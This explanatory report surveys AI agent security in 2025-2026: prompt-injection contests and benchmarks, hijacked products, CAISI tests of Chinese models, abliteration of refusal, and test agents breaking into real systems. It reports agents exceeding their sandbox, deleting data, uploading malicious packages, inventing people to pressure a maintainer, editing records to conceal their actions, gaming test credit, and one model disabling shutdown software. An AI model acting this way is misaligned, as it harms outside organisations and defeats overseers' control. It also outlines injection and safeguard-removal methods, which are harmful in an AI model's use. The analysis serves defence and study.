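The attackers were also people in the red-teaming contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with support from several competing developers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on the 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model, and that attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others.

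In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. In one, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary. A user who sees only a normal-looking summary has no reason to check further.

Dziemian and colleagues give these success rates, as shares of all attempts on each model:

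| Model | Developer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models also resisted attacks well. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% on agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when operating a computer, with 16.2% of attacks succeeding.

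Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often would not have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. That seems too generous to the models, because the rates reflect only what those participants managed in about three weeks, and a stronger attacker might do better.

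**Capability.** Across the 13 models, attacks tended to succeed less often against those that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, an exam of very hard science questions. That fits the expectation that smarter models should be better at noticing that something is wrong. But the correlation was −0.31, and one at least this strong would turn up about 30% of the time if there were no link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

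Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted attacks better, but Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. This makes sense because capable models follow instructions reliably, and attacks exploit that. Whether a model also learns whose instructions to ignore depends on how much its developer trains it to do so.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. They suggest that attacks get past strong safety training only by exploiting something basic in how models follow instructions, because strongly trained models have learned to ignore the simpler tricks that work on weakly trained ones.

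Some of this asymmetry would appear even if the models shared no deep weakness. If attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance, any attack strong enough to beat Opus would beat every weaker model, while most attacks that beat a weak model would fail on Opus. But the attacks that beat Opus did not work on every other model. Chance explains part of the shortfall, since many attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten. Models probably also have weak points of their own. For example, the strategies that worked best on open-weight models were partly different from those that worked best on Claude and GPT models.

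A group of 63 nearly identical attacks provides better evidence of a shared weakness. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. As a precaution, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, all of which had failed on every proprietary model, and privately gave the competing developers the data on their own models.

Developers seem to have made progress. In the reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a new public bounty for attacks on complete products. By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these attacks were another fixed list, and Kurakin,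 Karande and colleagues (2026), who reported the figure in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, doubted that it meant the problem was solved.

### Agents as attackers

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents working in eight pairs. Each could try an attack, see how the target responded, look up the best attempts so far and leave notes for the others. Together they had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

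In every scenario, the aim was to make the target take an action that was unrelated to its task but usually harmless. In one case, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the planted text had to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. Using harmless actions separates the ability to ignore planted instructions from the ability to recognise danger, which other tests mix together. A model might refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises the danger, but still follow planted instructions that look innocent. An attacker could also combine several innocent-looking steps to cause harm.

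The strongest attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, beat another copy of itself in 34% of scenarios and the six other models in 90% to 99%. Three of the six were earlier Gemini models. The other three were recent open-weight models from China (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), which each lost in 99% of scenarios despite doing well on tests of general ability.

How safe Argon looks depends heavily on which model attacks it. The earlier Gemini models almost never succeeded against it within 150 attempts, but Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios within the same limit. Tests using only the older attackers would have made it look practically immune. If stronger models keep making stronger attackers, a test result will become outdated even if the tested model doesn't change.

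The attackers became even more effective with experience. Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts in 65% of scenarios when it started without any known strategies and kept no record of what worked. When it could save successful strategies for later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%.

For these tests, Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, which are an important part of a real product. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, another attacker hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. But that attacker was weaker, had only 25 attempts and pursued openly harmful goals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the defences. Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on the model alone.

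Results from other recent benchmarks fall between these extremes. *INFUSE* (October 2026) found that attackers hijacked an average of 19.6% of runs across a range of models when a language model judged the outcomes, or 15.4% when automatic checks did. All of these rates depend on the attacker, the goal and the number of tries, so none of them is a general rate of hijacking.

### Attacks through images

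Many agents now view web pages as screenshots, so an attacker can plant an instruction in something visible on the page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. Their buttons led to a malicious download, a fake login form or a page asking for permissions, but the screenshot did not show the address each button led to.

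The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten attempts to adjust a page against it. Averaged over the defences, the adapted pages led the agent to carry out the harmful action about 92% of the time. But the original pop-ups had already succeeded about 90% of the time on an agent with no defence, so most of the defences barely helped even before the attacker adapted. Several had stopped almost all attacks in an older test, whose pop-ups openly stated what the attacker wanted.

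Adapting the attacks made the most difference against the few defences that had been working. A detector called SnapGuard held the original attacks to a success rate of 16% on one kind of agent and 24% on another, but the adapted attacks succeeded 81% and 78% of the time. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a test of the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether the page is malicious.

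Zhang and colleagues then retrained a different detector on their own attack pages. It stopped all of the original attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to between 39% and 77%, which few people would tolerate. Also, no attacker had adapted the pages to the retrained detector, so its perfect score should be treated with the same caution as the 0% for KataGo's first repair.

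The agents in the main experiment ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and a large commercial model might resist the attack better. However, the adapted pages also worked on two other open-weight models without further changes, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

### Flaws in products, 2025

Contests and benchmarks use simulated inboxes and websites. Researchers have also hijacked products that people use every day, which shows whether the companies' fixes last.

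In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers.

In September 2025, another security company, Radware, disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack that used planted text to extract data through Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. OpenAI blocked the attack. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that Radware then bypassed the block with modest effort and named the revived attack ZombieAgent. The data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer showed no sign of a breach.

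ZombieAgent could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations, and it could spread from one victim to others. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16 but did not explain how. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the fix removed the underlying weakness or only blocked this way of exploiting it.

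### The four demonstrations of July 2026

Four research teams published attacks on AI systems within about ten days in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, treats them as four versions of one flaw, though only one strictly involves text hijacking an agent that reads it.

*Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (Vedomosti, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker emails false instructions to an AI agent, which stores them in memory and acts on them later. The earlier ZombieAgent attack did much the same to ChatGPT, so OpenAI's December fix evidently did not end this kind of attack in general.

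Another of the four concerned Anthropic's Claude extension for the Chrome browser. Any other extension with permission to run scripts on Claude's website could fake a user's click to start one of nine preset tasks, three of which involve reading the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. By default, the user still has to approve the task, but it runs silently if they have turned approvals off.

Another company disclosed a related flaw, ClaudeBleed, in late April. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside extensions to the nine tasks. Previously, they could give Claude any instruction. Manifold Security reported the remaining gap on May 21. Clubic's *Claude pour Chrome* says that Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day, then closed it on the grounds that it was already tracking the problem as part of ClaudeBleed. Anthropic later marked its internal report as resolved, although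 the code had not changed.

The flaw was still unpatched on July 14, eight versions after the report. The Hacker News inspected the current release and confirmed the flaw in *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026). Manifold says one line of code would stop the fake clicks. This is an ordinary software bug that can be fixed completely, unlike the confusion between instructions and data.

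The remaining two are less directly about hijacking. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious examples in a model's training data could lead it to write insecure code while otherwise seeming normal. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* describes six weeks of tracking the connectors that link Claude and ChatGPT to other services. On average, a connector changed every nine minutes, sometimes gaining the ability to alter data as well as read it. An agent may therefore be able to do more damage than it could when the user approved the connection, though the change itself is not an attack.

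Vedomosti reports that researchers link the four through the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak secrets after reading a single malicious message. If it lacks any one, the leak fails even if the hijacking succeeds.

Anthropic used this approach for another flaw that came to light the same month. A web page had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose to open. As Willison (2026) explains, Anthropic stopped Claude's page-reading tool from following links found on the pages it fetched. A malicious page can still try to influence Claude, but it can no longer get data out that way.

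### Shared weaknesses and slow repairs

In August 2026, the security company Zenity showed that the same type of attack worked on AI browsers from five competing companies. Notebookcheck lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post could trigger the attack without the victim clicking on anything. Zenity had first demonstrated the flaw on Comet in March.

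According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attacks on Claude and Atlas could take over accounts and make purchases on Amazon. Zenity told Anthropic and OpenAI about them in late 2025 and early 2026, and neither company had patched them by August.

Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, that let hidden text on a web page make the tool rewrite its own settings and run an attacker's software. Amazon has fixed that flaw, but the list also includes one in Cursor, a competing tool, that could still be exploited in a current version at the end of July.

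All of these product flaws came to light through researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks on real victims. But Kurakin and colleagues mention a real use of planted instructions, by researchers who hid text in their papers asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. More serious attacks could easily go unnoticed, since the Gray Swan participants hid thousands of attacks from the user and ZombieAgent left no trace on the victim's machine. The shortage of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that there are few.

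It is also unclear how much competition has slowed the repairs. Vedomosti reports that the researchers think companies are connecting users to agents faster than they can remove the risks. Extra checks would help but would make agents slower, and speed and independence are among their main selling points. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make agents ask for approval less often than is safe. But this doesn't show that competition delayed any particular patch, and Anthropic's handling of the fake-click report seems at least as likely to reflect a mix-up over duplicate reports as competitive pressure.

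Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in their default or recommended configurations. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he said that planted text only delivered the attack and that the faults were in the harness, the software around the model. One part of the harness would approve a command because it looked safe, and another would publish the output by default, so together they leaked secrets that neither would have leaked alone.

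Anthropic patched each hole Meged reported and paid him for it. From each patch he could also tell what the company now treated as safe or unsafe, and so where to look next. By the last round, he was extracting secrets through a route that none of the earlier patches covered and that left nothing in the logs. Meged thinks the payments were fair and the patches competent, but that paying for one bug at a time encourages a company to consider a problem solved when attackers can still exploit it another way. Google described its own fix as an update to its "trust model", which he thinks better describes what needs fixing.

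## US government tests of Chinese AI models

Outside researchers often report flaws in American agents to the developers and later publish their findings. Much less is public about the weaknesses of Chinese models, partly because their developers release few test results. Arab48 (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine of those had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis warned that a missing result does not mean the company ran no test. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, adds that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy, so faults known to staff may never become public.

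CAISI, part of NIST in the US Department of Commerce, has published some of the most detailed outside tests of these models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, look for vulnerabilities in "adversary" AI and assess the state of international competition. It is also American AI companies' main government contact for testing, and part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI is therefore not neutral, though its measurements may still be sound.

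### How CAISI tests for hijacking

CAISI's current test, HijackEval, puts an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI plants an attack in this material and checks whether the agent carries out any part of the attacker's task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the test.

One version uses 31 attacks that anyone can find online. It covers four malicious tasks and three routes (email, calendar event and document), for a total of 12 combinations. For each model and combination, CAISI picks the most effective of the 31 attacks on one set of scenarios, then measures its success rate on another set. Using the same scenarios for both steps would inflate the result. For example, if all 31 attacks had a true success rate of 10% and CAISI tried each on 20 scenarios, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one attack would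 succeed in five or more scenarios by luck alone, and so appear to work at least 25% of the time.

In the other, adaptive version, a program searches for attacks tailored to the model, testing one candidate at a time, and CAISI tracks the success rate of the best attack so far. CAISI repeats the search five times because one search might do well by chance.

### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

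CAISI also tested jailbreaking, where the user tries to misuse the model. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The hijacking figure is harder to interpret, because a ratio doesn't show how common the problem is. An agent that is 12 times as likely as another to obey an attacker might do so 60% of the time compared with the other's 5%, or 12% compared with 1%.

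The ratio also depends on the choice of American models. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks also succeeded more often on Gemini than on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI's reference models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models resisted attacks well in the contest. A comparison with Google's models might have shown a much smaller gap.

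Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Republican congressman Darin LaHood hoped it would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. The evaluation also had a commercial use, since it found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

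CAISI has since published results less favorable to American companies. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 also included a good result for a Chinese model on hijacking. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would probably have left these results out.

### GLM-5.2 in 2026

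GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. None of the public attacks hijacked it in CAISI's test. It also seemed to withstand more rounds of the automated search than the other open-weight models tested, though fewer than the closed US models. CAISI calls GLM-5.2 "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

As in earlier cases, it would be unwise to infer from GLM-5.2's score of zero against a list of public attacks that the model could withstand a determined attacker. Z.ai may have trained on some of those attacks. Google DeepMind's attacking agents later hijacked the next version, GLM-5.3, in nearly every scenario, though the two results are not directly comparable because the agents mostly sought harmless actions.

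GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse had mixed results. CAISI sent it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). No malicious purpose was stated in these tasks, and a real attacker wouldn't have to state one either. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

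### Unequal test conditions

CAISI ran the US models through their developers' cloud services. For the hijacking and misuse tests, it kept the services' system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers without adding safeguards of this kind. These tests therefore compared the US models and their safeguards with the Chinese model alone.

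This is a fair comparison for a company planning to download the model and run it without extra safeguards. It may mislead someone using Z.ai's own service, and CAISI warns that tests through the developers' services could give different results. The setup can matter a great deal. In Anzen Research's independent audit of Moonshot's Kimi K3, some of the model's refusal scores partly reflected the hosting company's filters, and its rate of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations.

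When CAISI measured what models could do, it switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, because refusals would have lowered their scores. Testing without safeguards is a reasonable way to measure a model's full ability, and testing with them is a reasonable way to measure the protection its customers get, but both choices happen to favour the US models.

Missing filters probably don't explain DeepSeek's poor results on jailbreaking. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service. The model blocked every harmful request when they asked directly. They then tried three ways around its safeguards, and each worked at least 99.6% of the time overall. The easiest took about 15 minutes and reused a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed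 a publicly known weakness.

The hijacking tests have other limits. The automated search covered only one malicious task and one route for delivering it, so it can't show whether a model that resists instructions in an email would also resist them in a calendar event. HijackEval is also private, which keeps developers from training on its scenarios but prevents Z.ai and independent researchers from checking the results.

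Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching US models within a few months. An agent that recognises a simulated office might be more careful than usual, or less careful because nothing real is at stake, so it is hard to know which way this would bias CAISI's comparison.

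### Tests by other groups

Results from independent jailbreaking tests mostly match CAISI's. In early 2025, Cisco found that DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts it was given, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time, according to Fortune (2025). CAISI also tested R1, but compared it with newer American models, and also found a wide gap.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, also found weaknesses in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when it ran 34 evaluations of the model in October 2026. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several evaluations, but could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. When it was warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This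 fell to 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and says it received no money or special access from the company. Fangcun's findings make it harder to dismiss concerns about DeepSeek's models as American propaganda. But they don't show whether American models are safer, because the published comparisons were only with earlier DeepSeek models.

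The developers have said little in response. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to a request for comment on Fangcun's findings, though the company says in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models. Z.ai published no hijacking or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai was more forthcoming about GLM-5.3. In August 2026, before releasing the weights, it said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security checks and planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

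### Whether the gap is closing

Most of CAISI's evaluations say more about ability than about robustness:

| Model | Published | Ability | Hijacking | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | R1-0528 hijacked 12 times as often as US models | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak |
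| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modestly better than V3.1 | No result | No result |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | No successful public attacks | Mixed |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | Well behind the best US models at cyberattacks | No result | Did not prevent attempts at cyberattacks |

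CAISI estimates these lags with a statistical model from educational testing. The chance that an AI model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, both of which CAISI estimates from results on many benchmarks. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an ability score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On this scale, if V4 Pro solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of them.

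DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI estimated about eight. CAISI's estimate seems more reliable because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were private, so V4 Pro's developers could not have trained on those.

The gap in cyber capabilities narrowed in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) then jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

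*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier, only to selected users because of its hacking ability. On a test using flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

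Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. It suggests that the overall gap could widen again, to about nine months, if tighter limits on access to advanced chips and on training with US models' outputs hold Chinese developers back.

None of this shows whether Chinese models are becoming harder to hijack, because the table has only two hijacking results, for models from different companies, measured against different US models. The GLM-5.2 result is good evidence that one Chinese developer can build a model that withstands well-known attacks, but much weaker evidence about Chinese models in general, particularly since CAISI found the other open-weight models it tested alongside GLM-5.2 less robust.

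### Removing safeguards from open weights

Even a model that scores well at refusing harmful requests has limited protection against misuse once anyone can download it. Someone who runs it on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters and monitoring, and can also modify the weights to remove its trained tendency to refuse.

They can do this by continuing its training on examples of compliance, or through a technique called abliteration, which takes less computation. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in these numbers. The direction is roughly the average list for harmful requests minus the average list for harmless ones. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is one of the lists, then h − (h·r)r is the same list with the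 part along r removed. A person with the weights can edit them so that the model never produces that part. The model then loses most of its ability to refuse but keeps most of its other abilities.

Fasano and colleagues edited the weights of GLM-5.3. The original model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, but the edited version refused only 6% of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Without editing the weights, they got past the safeguards 64% of the time with a deceptive prompt and 92% of the time by writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it.

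The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, estimates that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Running the full model at a useful speed takes far more hardware than most people own, although they can rent it. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. The same would apply to American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

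Resistance to hijacking is different, because the person running the model usually wants to keep that protection. A thief who sends an agent a malicious email can't edit the weights on the victim's server, so GLM-5.2's hijacking score still matters to a business that uses the model. But the thief can download the same model and practise attacking it in private, as the attackers did with KataGo. If the thief finds an attack that works, Z.ai can release a better version but cannot repair the copies people already have.

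Many of those people are American. The House committees investigated US companies' use of Chinese models and sought documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool. They found that low prices and the freedom to customise the models were major attractions, and argued that the US needs an open-weight competitor. They also described open release as a Chinese strategy to win users abroad. If they are right, competition has helped put models with removable safeguards into wide use, and US companies that adopt them take on the weaknesses of their rivals' models.

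## Break-ins during safety tests at rival developers in 2026

Competing developers can share a weakness without using each other's models, for example by hiring the same contractor. In 2026, AI agents being tested at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Agents that UK AISI was testing tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. These agents were trying to complete an exercise and went outside it, though nobody had hijacked them or told them to attack a real target.

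The exercises measured hacking ability, and the results help developers decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Most were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a computer on a test network and retrieve a secret piece of text called the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks, as CAISI did when it measured what models could do. Switching them off is safe only if the agent cannot reach real systems or leaves them alone.

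The public learned of the break-ins in a very different order from the one in which they happened:

| Tester and model | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September 9 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | April or later | July 30 |
| Google, a Gemini model | May | September 18 |
| OpenAI, mainly a research model (Hugging Face) | July 9 to 19 | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 |
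| UK AISI, mainly Claude Mythos 5 | July 25 to 28 | August 4 |
| OpenAI, a separate incident | Before August 4 | August 4 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Before August 5 | August 5 |

Irregular, an Israeli security company, provided the test environments for the Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents, and for an OpenAI incident that ComplexDiscovery distinguishes from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and UK AISI ran the other two tests themselves.

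### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they left each other messages on a shared internal service, got online and looked for solutions. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

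Most of the agents already had the correct flag. But some had read about the test online and concluded that the flag alone would not earn credit, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of more. OpenAI's version of the test did not have the extra check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

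Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI received a security alert about its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the intrusion the next day. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

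OpenAI has since isolated its test machines more strictly and extended the monitoring to all tests in which its most capable models use tools. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes reviewing 141,006 test runs from July 23 and finding three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

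In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In one of those runs, it downloaded user data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public Python repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware, but one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour. The third, an unreleased research model, lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. It then broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognising the company's name.

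Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything.

The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic's first review missed it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic found the run in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

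Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on July 23. It has since set requirements for outside testers and added monitors that halt a run if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Its pre-release testing now includes an exercise with no permitted solution.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

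In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

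Anthropic found no concealment or coordination in its own four incidents, but UK AISI's findings show that Mythos 5 sometimes engages in such behavior.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team spotted them through general network monitoring, because it had no live monitoring of the agents themselves. UK AISI is now adding this, along with finer controls on internet access, and will check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

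### Meta and Google

Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). A US senator wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask about Meta's containment and live detection (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

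Google's Gemini used basic techniques to break into three companies in separate runs of a capture-the-flag exercise. As at Anthropic, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that Gemini stopped in each case when it recognised that the systems were real. Google contacted the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

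### Why this counts as brittleness

These models had passed their developers' checks, then behaved much worse in conditions the checks had not covered. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

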